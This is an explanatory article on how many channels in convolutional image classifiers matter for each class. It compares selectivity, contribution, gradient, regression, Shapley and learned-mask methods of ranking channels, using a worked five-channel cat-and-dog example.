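# Class-specific channel sparsity and modularity in convolutional networks

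## Channels, class scores and what "few channels per class" can mean

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled photographs to sort new ones into classes such as "cat", "dog" or "violin". An image passes through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that are high wherever a particular visual pattern occurs. The patterns range from edges and patches of colour in early layers to textures and parts of objects in later ones. ResNet-50, a standard classifier since 2015, ends with 2,048 channels and distinguishes 1,000 classes.

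Since the early 2010s, researchers have asked how many of these channels matter for recognising any one class, and whether each class has its own channels or shares them with other classes. Published answers range from a single channel to several hundred. Some of that variation comes from differences between the networks, and much of it from differences in how experiments define "matter".

### From an image to a class score

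The working part of a convolutional layer is the filter, a small block of learned weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each input value by the weight that covers it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Usually it then replaces a negative result with zero, a step known as ReLU. It repeats this at every position. In the notation of *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), where $x_{ij}$ is the patch at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias of filter $k$, the output is

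$$a_{ijk} = \max(w_k \cdot x_{ij} + b_k,\ 0).$$

A filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights when it is applied to a colour image, nine each for red, green and blue. The grid of values it produces is one channel, so a layer with 256 filters outputs 256 channels. A filter deeper in the network normally has weights for every channel of the layer before it. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, its channel can serve as a map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) treats each channel as a map of where a visual pattern is present in the image.

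A class label says nothing about position, so most classifiers of the last decade discard position before the final step. They do it by global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) gives a typical case: 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 × 7, so that the mean for one channel runs over 49 values. Call that mean $z_k$, the activation of channel $k$. The last layer then computes a score for every class $c$:

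$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} z_k.$$

Here $w_{ck}$ is the weight connecting channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the class's bias. The product $w_{ck} z_k$ is the channel's contribution to the score, and it can be negative. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula but sum over positions instead of taking the mean, which only rescales the weights. They also set the bias to zero because they found that it hardly affects accuracy.

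The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores. The most important difference is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

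Two older designs differ in ways that affect how to interpret the early experiments. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling and designed the last layer to have exactly one channel per class, with the channel averages fed directly into the softmax. AlexNet (2012) and VGG (2014) instead place additional fully connected layers between the last convolutional channels and the class scores, so a convolutional channel has no single weight for "cat".

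### Five channels and a cat

Suppose a network has only five channels after pooling, two classes and no biases, and receives a picture of a cat.

| Channel | Activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.00 | 3.60 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
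| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.20 | +1.60 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 5.95 | 4.45 | +1.50 |

The cat score is 1.5 higher than the dog score. Channel 1 supplies two thirds of the cat score, but setting it to zero leaves 1.95 for cat and 0.85 for dog, so the network still predicts "cat" by a margin of 1.1. Channel 1 might respond to fur, which raises the dog score almost as much. Channel 4 supplies less than a third of the cat score, but without it the scores are 4.15 for cat and 4.25 for dog, and the network predicts "dog". Channel 5 is the second most active of the five channels but has no effect on the outcome.

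So a channel can be active without contributing much, or contribute a lot without being necessary. Whether a channel is necessary also depends on the other channels. Channel 4 is necessary here only because channel 3 shifts the result towards "dog". With both switched off, the network again predicts "cat", by a margin of 0.5.

To test whether a set of channels is sufficient, we keep those channels and remove all the others. Channel 4 alone is sufficient, with class scores of 1.8 against 0.2. Channel 1 alone is also sufficient, at 4 against 3.6, although the network can do without it. Even the weak channel 2 passes, at 0.2 against 0.1. The test is easy to pass with two classes, but in a network with a thousand classes the remaining channels must score the correct class above 999 others. "Sufficient" therefore means little unless we know how many classes were competing and how much accuracy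 had to be retained.

Selectivity compares a channel's responses across classes, so it can't be seen in a single image. Suppose that channel 5 outputs 3 for every cat and 0 for every dog, while channel 1 averages 4 for cats and 3.8 for dogs. Channel 5 is the most selective channel in the example. A probe, which is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations, could tell cats from dogs perfectly using channel 5 alone. But the network's own last layer gives that channel the same tiny weight for both classes, so it doesn't use the difference. A probe can therefore show that a channel distinguishes two classes without showing that the network uses the channel to do so. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) contains the earliest counts of filters per class. Those counts rest on newly trained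 linear classifiers, so they are probe results.

These gaps occur in real networks. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, point out that a highly active channel may lower the score, as channel 3 does on a small scale, and that networks also represent features that don't affect the decision. They measure necessity by removing a class's top channels and sufficiency by keeping only those channels. The two measures can give different results. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) reports both for networks that several devices trained on their own data, with a server averaging the results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing the channels identified for a class reduced its accuracy to nearly zero in almost every case. Birds were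 the exception, because backup pathways took over.

There is some evidence that channels like channel 1 are common. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared Grad-CAM heat maps, which show the image regions behind a class score, for a network's first and second choices. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the test found no evidence that the typical overlap between the hottest 5% of pixels in each map fell below half. This support is indirect, because heat maps show regions and not channels, but it is what one would expect if much of the score for a class came from evidence that its nearest rival shares. Because raw class scores can include such shared evidence, *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) judges a channel's relevance against the margin instead. It considers separately how far other channels in the layer duplicate that channel's signal.

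### Sparse activations, sparse contributions, sparse weights

"Sparse" means that most of the values in a list are zero or close to it. For one class, the list can hold activations, contributions or weights, and the choice affects how sparse the list is.

The earliest measurements were of activations. In an AlexNet-type network, Agrawal and colleagues found that 87.5% of the responses in the first convolutional layer were non-zero, against 27.7% in the fifth. Counts of this kind are easy to misread, and layer width accounts for much of the contrast that Williamson and colleagues found between DenseNet-201 and other networks. They counted a channel as active if its mean exceeded 0.001. DenseNet's last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class, while the corresponding layers of ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt had several hundred, and they took this as a sign of a compact, selective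 code. However, that DenseNet layer has only 32 channels, so a count just under 20 would be more than half of them. The normalisation layer that follows has 1,920 channels, because every layer in a DenseNet block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. Its typical count was around 1,050, again a little over half.

Contributions tend to be sparser than activations. The Hoyer index puts a number on this: it is 0 when all values in a list are equally large and 1 when a single value is non-zero. For $n$ values it is

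$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_k |v_k| \,/\, \sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

In the cat example the index is 0.26 for the activations, 0.35 for the cat weights and 0.64 for the contributions to the cat score. The contributions are the most concentrated because a channel needs both a large activation and a large weight to contribute much. Melander and colleagues also found that contributions were sparser than activations in ResNet-50, at every layer they examined and over all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The contributions grew sparser with depth. In the middle of a network no single weight links a channel to a class, so they used Integrated Gradients, which adds up how strongly the score responds to a channel as its activation grows from a baseline to its actual value. They measured contributions to the highest class score, not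 the margin, so a channel like channel 1 counts in full. This leaves open how concentrated the evidence between rival classes is.

Sparse weights are usually something that researchers impose. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the 2,048 pooled channels of a ResNet-50 and fitted a new last layer under a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. About 20 channels per class were enough for good accuracy on ImageNet. Their comparison of the two last layers is instructive:

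| Last layer | All channels | Only the 10 largest weights per class | All but those 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Refitted, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the original network, the ten channels with the largest weights for each class were not fully sufficient, and the network still got more than half the images right without them. After refitting, which changed only the last layer and not the channels, the top ten were nearly sufficient and close to indispensable. The result shows that about 20 channels contain enough information to identify a class, but it does not show how many the original network relied on.

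A channel can also stand for two unrelated things even when the weights are sparse. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start from a classifier that assigns each class at most five features, with every weight either 0 or 1. When they trained it on a mixture of bird and car photographs, it used some of its features for both birds and cars.

### One detector per class, or a pattern over many

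Two opposing ideas from neuroscience underlie the counting of channels per class. In the first, recognition ends in a dedicated detector, the "grandmother cell". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon cures a man of his troubled relationship with his mother by ablating the brain cells that encode her, then moves on to studying grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units". In the second idea, the distributed code, only a pattern across many cells represents the grandmother, and each of those cells is also active for other things.

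Recordings from epilepsy patients later revealed cells that looked much like Lettvin's. In the usual procedure, described in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), patients look at about 100 pictures, six times each, and some neurons fire for only a few of them. The best-known neuron fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that it also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Testing 100 pictures also cannot rule out responses to pictures that weren't shown. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) assigns a sparse code of such "concept cells" to the hippocampus and more distributed representations to the neocortex, so the brain may well use both kinds of code.

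*An extension of the localist representation theory* lists several definitions of a grandmother cell, which differ on whether they concern only the cell's selectivity or also its use. Charles Gross defines it as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex stimulus. Jeffrey Bowers adds that it does not directly contribute to representing anything else. Agrawal and colleagues applied a testable version of the idea to image classifiers, in which a grandmother-cell filter for cats fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. They found a few such filters, but the code was mostly distributed. Filters that fail this test can still be useful. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) review work in which neurons without clear preferences carry substantial information about a task, especially when analysed as a population. Counting channels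 cannot establish that a network contains a module, which is a densely connected group with a function of its own.

When a class depends on only a few channels, a person can look at them and roughly predict what the network will do. Wong and colleagues tested this by showing people five of the features behind an unnamed class and asking which of three images the network would match best to that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the last layer was sparse, but only 36% when it was dense, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

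Whether classes share channels matters even more for editing, because a change meant for one class can affect others that use the same channels. *SALVE* (2025) looks for features that respond consistently to one class in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and uses them to steer changes to the network's weights. Suppose an engineer wants the five-channel network to stop recognising cats. If they delete channel 1, the largest contributor to the cat score, the network still classifies the picture as a cat, and the dog score falls by 3.6 points. Deleting channel 4 instead stops the network from recognising the cat in this picture and lowers the dog score by only 0.2.

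## How channels are ranked for one class

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels. The effect of removing one depends on which others remain, and there are $2^{512}$ possible sets of channels, too many to test. Researchers therefore give each channel a score for the class, rank the channels by score, and remove or keep them in that order. The number of channels counted as "important" depends on the score used.

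The scores that need the least computation use only a channel's responses to labelled images, or only the network's weights. More computationally demanding scores are found by tracing a channel's effect through the later layers to the class score, or by switching off many combinations of channels and recording the network's prediction for each.

### Scores from activations

The selectivity index compares a channel's mean response to one class with its mean response to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They averaged each channel over all positions, then over the images of each class, and computed

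$$\text{selectivity}_k = \frac{\mu_{k,\max} - \mu_{k,-\max}}{\mu_{k,\max} + \mu_{k,-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{k,\max}$ is channel $k$'s mean for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{k,-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

This finds channels with a favourite class, but it doesn't rank channels for a class of the researcher's choosing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, put any class $c$ in the place of the favourite:

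$$\text{select}(k,c) = \frac{\mu_{k,c} - \mu_{k,-c}}{\mu_{k,c} + \mu_{k,-c}}.$$

A channel that responds only to cats scores 1 for the class "cat", and a channel that responds to everything except cats scores −1. Scoring every channel for every class takes one pass of the labelled images through the network.

In the five-channel network, if the activations in the cat picture (4, 1, 0.5, 2 and 3) are the averages for all cats, and dogs average 3.8, 1, 2, 0.5 and 0, then the index for "cat" is 0.03 for channel 1, 0 for channel 2, −0.6 for channel 3, 0.6 for channel 4 and 1 for channel 5. Channel 5 ranks first, although the last layer does not use the difference between cats and dogs in that channel.

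Another weakness of the index is that it ignores the size of the activations, because it is a ratio. A channel that averages 0.003 for cats and 0.001 for the rest gets the same 0.5 as a channel that averages 30 and 10. When there are many classes, the index can also be high for a channel that responds to many of them. If a channel outputs 1 for each of 20 dog breeds and 0 for the other 980 classes of ImageNet, its index for any one of those breeds is 0.96, because its mean over the remaining 999 classes is only about 0.02. Even a channel that responds equally to 100 classes gets 0.82. Morcos and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a channel with a little information about every class gets a low index. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a channel's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and obtained similar results.

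A high index doesn't guarantee that the network needs the channel. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective channels from a trained ResNet-50 hurts accuracy less than removing random ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used class correlation, the ordinary correlation between a channel's activation and the network's probability for the class over a set of images. This measure takes the network's output into account, but it doesn't show whether the channel affects that output. Channel 5 would again rank high, because its activation is high whenever the network predicts "cat".

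Means alone can also hide how well a channel separates two classes. A channel that averages 4 for cats and 2 for everything else is a good cat detector if its responses hardly vary, and a poor one if they range from 0 to 10. Liu, Wentzlaff and Kung (2020), in *Rethinking Class-Discrimination Based CNN Channel Pruning*, compared six scores that take more of the distribution into account. The best of them was symmetric divergence,

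$$\text{SD} = \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_r^2} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_c^2}\right) + \frac12\,\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_r)^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2} - 1,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance for the class, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r^2$ those for the rest. They computed it for each class against all others and then combined the results over classes, because they wanted to prune the network, that is, to make it smaller by removing channels for good. To rank channels for one class, we can stop before the combining step.

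Their comparison also shows roughly how much the choice of score matters. They removed 30% of the channels in every layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Symmetric divergence preserved 8 points more accuracy than maximum mean discrepancy, one of the closest alternatives. After the pruned networks were trained further, the gap was only about half a point. So accuracy reported only after retraining is weak evidence of whether a pruning study's ranking was right for the original network.

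Symmetric divergence doesn't distinguish between increases and decreases in activation, so a channel that becomes less active for cats can score as high as one that becomes more active. The score can also be above zero when the means are equal. For example, it is 1.125 if the means are equal and one variance is four times the other.

### Ranking images, and counting how often a channel fires

Agrawal and colleagues used average precision to look for grandmother-cell filters. The ten images that excite a filter most are not enough to identify one, because even if all ten show cats, the filter may not respond to most other cats. To compute average precision for cats, one sorts the images by the filter's response, strongest first, finds the share of cats among the images up to and including each cat, and averages those shares. If the order is cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, the shares are 1, 1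 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. A filter scores 1 only if it responds more strongly to every cat than to any other image.

They calculated average precision for each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, keeping only the strongest of a filter's 36 position values for each image, and ranked the filters separately for each of 20 object classes. Average precision depends only on the order of the images, so the scale of a channel's values doesn't affect it. A channel that responds at random gets roughly the class's share of the images, which is 5% with 20 equally common classes and 0.1% with 1,000, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

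For a summary of whole layers, Agrawal and colleagues used class entropy. They took the images for which a filter's response exceeded a threshold and measured how mixed their labels were:

$$H_k = -\sum_c p_{c\mid k} \log_2 p_{c\mid k},$$

where $p_{c\mid k}$ is the share of those images that belong to class $c$. The entropy is 0 if the filter fires for a single class, 2 bits if it fires equally for four classes, and 4.3 bits if it fires equally for all 20. To avoid relying on one threshold, they measured the area under the curve of entropy values. Filters became more selective from the first layer to the last. Entropy doesn't indicate which class a filter prefers, so to rank filters for "cat" one has to go back to the shares themselves.

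A still simpler score is the firing rate, the proportion of a class's images, or of positions in those images, where the channel's output is above zero. Pruning researchers usually use its complement, the average percentage of zeros. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) uses this percentage and several other scores, including average activation for a class. Another of its scores multiplies a filter's entropy (here, how varied its outputs are) by its mean activation, because a filter with varied but tiny outputs contributes little.

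Agrawal and colleagues found that converting every feature to 1 or 0, for "on" or "off", barely reduced the performance of the classifiers they trained on AlexNet's features. General-purpose channels are a bigger problem than this loss of detail, because they fire for almost everything. Channel 1 in the example could have a firing rate of 100% for both cats and dogs.

Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, looked at the arrangement of a channel's strong responses instead of their size. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each channel is a grid of 14 × 14. They treated the grid as a list of links between 14 points, so that a strong value in row 3, column 9 links points 3 and 9. They then added links from the strongest value downwards and noted after how many the first hole appeared, meaning a loop that no triangles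 fill in. If this number hardly varies across the images of a class, the channel gets a high score:

$$E_k = \frac{\varepsilon_k}{H_k},$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of the numbers and $\varepsilon_k$ is the share of images in which a hole appears within 50 steps. If that share is too low, the score is zero.

The score is odd because a link between a row and a column has no obvious visual meaning. Zhao and Zhang present the idea behind it as a conjecture, but they also tested the score directly. They ranked all 512 channels for the hognose snake from 100 images, and removing the top 17 cut accuracy on that class from 58% to 9%. The top of the rankings based on 100 images also agreed more than 90% with the top of a ranking based on 1,000.

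### Scores from weights

When the last layer works directly on the pooled channels, the channels can be ranked for each class by that layer's weights $w_{ck}$, without any images. Wong and colleagues used this ranking when they kept or removed the ten channels with the largest weights. Its weakness is that a channel with a large weight may rarely be active.

Another weakness is that two networks that make identical predictions can give different rankings, because the softmax probabilities don't change when every class score shifts by the same amount. For example, adding 5 to the weight from channel 1 to every class adds $5z_1$ to every score. The probabilities stay the same, but channel 1 now has by far the largest weight for every class. Subtracting a channel's average weight over all classes from each of its weights fixes this. In the five-channel network, this changes the cat weights from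 1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.05, −0.6, 0.4 and 0. Channel 4 now ranks first, and channel 1 drops from first place to a tie with channel 2.

Deeper in the network there is no weight from a channel to a class, and researchers often fall back on the filter norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's own weights:

$$\lVert w_k \rVert_1 = \sum_j |w_{k,j}|.$$

The norm of a filter's weights is the same for every class, so it can't produce a separate ranking for cats. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a network with ReLU, we can multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 without changing the network's output.

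In practice, a channel's norm gives some indication of its importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing channels with larger norms from AlexNet networks trained to recognise places tended to cause larger drops in both overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-hit class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates how important the unit is.

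Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption behind such scores. The "neurons" in the title are single weights, not channels. A filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 contains 4,608 weights. The experiments used LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 and a reduced, 100-class version of ImageNet.

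The researchers first ranked all the weights by size and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. On CIFAR-10, the largest 10% of weights and the most important 10% shared only slightly more than a quarter of their members, compared with the tenth expected by chance. The large weights still mattered as a group. Adding the same small constant to each of the largest 10% lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. When the researchers removed the largest 10% and retrained the rest of the network, accuracy did not recover within 20 epochs (passes through the training images). In the ResNets, the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and accuracy recovered almost fully after the removal of other parts of the top 10%.

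The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the ranking by importance is unreliable for the ResNets. They also note that removing so many large weights takes away much of the network's capacity, which could explain part of the failure to recover. Overall, the results support using weight size to judge groups of weights, but give little reason to trust it for individual weights. Chen and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so they did not test whether the channels with large last-layer weights for "cat" are the ones that matter for recognizing cats.

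### Contributions and gradients

With global average pooling, the contribution of a channel to the score for class $c$ is exactly $w_{ck}z_k$. For earlier layers, the simplest substitute is activation times gradient. The gradient $\partial s_c / \partial a_{ijk}$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the channel's value at position $(i,j)$ changes. Multiplying it by that value and adding up over positions gives

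$$C_{kc} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ijk}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_{ijk}}.$$

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the gradient at each of the 49 positions is $w_{ck}/49$, and the sum is again $w_{ck}z_k$. Grad-CAM makes its heat maps from the same quantities, averaging the gradient over positions to get each channel's weight. Scoring all the channels of a layer takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Researchers can use the gradient of the margin instead of the class score to remove evidence shared with the nearest rival class.

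The method fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose the later layers compute $s = 1 - \max(1 - a, 0)$, which rises until the activation $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is also zero, even though switching the channel off would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Melander and colleagues used, avoids this problem by taking the average gradient along the way from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activation:

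$$\text{IG}_{kc} = \sum_{i,j} (a_{ijk} - a'_{ijk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_{ijk}}\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the score. In general, the contributions of all channels in a layer sum to the class score at the actual activations minus the class score at the baseline.

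The sum is fixed, but how it is divided among the channels depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, channel 3 in the five-channel network contributes −0.20 to the cat score. If the baseline is instead the average over equal numbers of cats and dogs, it is 1.25 for channel 3. The channel's activation in the cat picture is 0.5, so its contribution becomes −0.4 × (0.5 − 1.25) = +0.30. Channel 3 therefore counts against "cat" when we compare it with zero and in favour of "cat" when we compare it with its average. The contribution of channel 1, which is high for both animals, falls from 4.00 to 0.10. Both sets of contributions are correct, but they are measured relative to different baselines.

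In deeper networks, the path from the baseline can also pass through combinations of activations that no real image produces. The integral takes more computation too, because software approximates it with a series of steps, each requiring its own backward pass.

Neuron conductance, a related score, measures how much of the change in the output passes through each channel as the input moves in steps from a baseline image to the real one. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) reports that computing it for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 19 hours on 100 machines with 50 steps and 100 images.

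### CHIP: switching channels off at random

Gradients describe an intact network, or one whose activations all shrink together. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, instead switched off random sets of channels and used regression to work out which of them mattered for each class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Place a gate behind every channel of one layer. An open gate passes the channel on unchanged, and a closed gate replaces it with zeros. All other layers stay intact.
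2. Choose at random how many gates to leave open, and then which ones.
3. Run an image through the gated network. Record the mean of each channel after the gates and the network's prediction for every class.
4. Repeat this with 100 perturbed networks for each image. For VGG16, with about 1.3 million training images, this comes to around a hundred million perturbed networks.
5. For each class, fit a linear regression that predicts the class's probability from the recorded channel means. The regression weights are the importance scores.

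For class $c$, the regression finds the weights $\beta_c$ that minimise

$$\frac12 \sum_n h(d_n) \sum_s f_c(x_s)\,\big[\beta_c \cdot z_{s,n} - g_c(x_s, d_n)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_{ck}|.$$

Here $x_s$ is an image, $d_n$ is a setting of the gates, $z_{s,n}$ is the channel means after the gates, and $g_c$ is the gated network's prediction for the class. The two factors in front of the bracket determine how much each observation counts. The factor $f_c(x_s)$ is the intact network's prediction, so the fit depends mostly on images that the network assigns to the class. The factor $h(d_n) = \exp(-m_n/\sigma^2)$, where $m_n$ is the number of closed gates, makes nearly intact networks count more. The last term, the L1 penalty, increases with every non-zero weight.

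Cui and colleagues found that only a small subset of the 512 channels in VGG16's last convolutional layer was important for each class. They compared the bullfrog, tree frog and zebra classes, first by the ten most important channels and then by all channels with more than a thousandth of the top channel's importance. The two frog classes shared more important channels than the tree frog and zebra classes did.

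The method's strength is its random gates, which switch one channel off while another stays on. Without them, a channel for stripes and a channel for hooves may always fire together in ordinary images, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects.

But the finding that few channels matter comes largely from the penalty. The fitting procedure repeatedly moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and weights closer to zero than that amount become zero. In the five-channel network, the cat weights are 1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.05. One such step leaves four of them non-zero if the amount is 0.1, three if it is 0.3 and two if it is 0.5, although the network is the same each time. A larger $\lambda$ makes the amount larger, and Cui and colleagues do not give the value of $\lambda$ they used.

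The paper reports how well the scores locate objects. For each image, the researchers multiplied the channels by their importance, added them up and drew a box around the brightest region. The top prediction had the wrong class or a badly placed box in 51.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM, so the weights do pick out channels that respond to the object. But a sparse fit doesn't show how many channels the original network relies on, which is also true of the refitted last layer of Wong and colleagues. The sparse result could still be informative if the few selected channels predicted the class probability almost as well as all 512, or if removing them destroyed recognition of the class, but the paper tests neither.

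The comparison of frogs and zebras uses only three classes, and the zebra and the tree frog would look separate by chance alone. Two random lists of ten channels out of 512 share 0.2 channels on average, so unrelated lists usually have no overlap. An overlap of several channels between the frogs would be more informative, and it would make sense because they look alike.

Classes can share channels even when each class has a short list of important ones. VGG16 distinguishes 1,000 classes. If each has ten important channels, the lists contain 10,000 entries drawn from 512 channels, so the average channel appears on the lists of about 20 classes.

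### Shapley values

Testing channels one at a time can miss those that back each other up. If two channels are exact copies and the network needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, and both appear worthless. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging a channel's effect over all possible sets of other channels. For a network with a set $N$ of $n$ channels, it is

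$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{k\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where $V(S)$ is the performance of the network when only the channels in $S$ work. For a ranking by class, $V$ is the share of the class's images that the network recognises. The binomial coefficient gives every size of set the same total weight.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only one that satisfies a few reasonable conditions. The values add up to the performance of the whole network. A channel that never makes a difference gets zero, and two interchangeable channels get the same value, so the two copies above share the credit. Finally, the values are additive, so if every class has the same number of images, a channel's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual classes. A channel that helps one class and harms another can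 therefore have an overall value near zero.

In the five-channel network, let $V$ be 1 if the cat score is higher than the dog score and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 0.25 for channels 1 and 2, −0.25 for channel 3, 0.75 for channel 4 and 0 for channel 5. Channels 1 and 2 tie, although channel 1 contributes 20 times as much to the cat score. Each of them can change the decision to "cat" only when the other is absent and so are channels 3 and 4. If $V$ were the cat score itself, the Shapley values would be the contributions from the last section, which are 4.00, 0.20, −0.20, 1.80 and 0.15.

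Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, too many to compute the formula exactly. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the result by removing filters one by one in many random orders and averaging the drop in performance that follows each filter's removal. They avoid most of the computation by stopping the removals once the network is close to useless, and by taking further samples only for filters that could still belong to the top 100. Even so, the ranking for overall accuracy took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

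Inception-v3 stops working once a random tenth of its filters are removed. The formula gives equal weight to networks of every size, but most of them don't work at all, so no channel makes a difference in them. With the first shortcut, the values therefore describe, in effect, how much a channel helps while up to about 10% of the others are missing.

The filters ranked highest by this method are critical to the network's accuracy. Removing the top 10 lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance.

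To rank filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou first set aside the 20% of filters (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest. In the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the class and left overall performance intact. Carousel recognition fell to 20% after 10 filters were removed and to 8% after 20. When the filters were ranked by conductance instead, it fell to 64% and 40%.

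These results show that a few dozen filters can be necessary for a class, but the class may depend on more. The ranking leaves out filters that are important in general, and the network probably needs some of those for carousels too. Leaving them out also helps explain why the network still recognized the other classes. The test was small, with 25 images per class for the ranking and 25 for the test, so 8% is two carousel images.

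A channel's rank can also depend on how the channel is switched off, even when the rest of the experiment is the same. Ghorbani and Zou fix a filter's output at its average to keep the signal to the next layer at its usual level. Morcos and colleagues set activations to zero, after finding that fixing them at the average did more damage to their networks.

### Masks that a network learns for each class

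Instead of testing channels in a finished network, researchers can add a dial for every combination of channel and class and let training set the dials. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Carrying out CNN Channel Pruning in a White Box*, gave each channel $k$ one mask value $M_{ck}$ per class. When an image of class $c$ passes through the network, the channel's output is multiplied by that value. Training minimises the usual classification error $\mathcal{L}$ plus a penalty that pulls the masks towards zero:

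$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_k \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c M_{ck}^2}.$$

A mask value stays large only if the channel helps the network recognise the class. In VGG16, for example, one channel responds to text. It can help the network recognise digital watches, but it is mostly inactive for dogs and pandas.

Unlike the penalty in CHIP, this one treats all the mask values of a channel as a group, so it weakens channels that are of little use to any class and puts less pressure on individual values to become exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they wanted to measure contributions rather than force sparsity. They then added up each channel's values over all classes and pruned the channels with the lowest totals. Before they are added up, the values for a single class rank the channels for that class.

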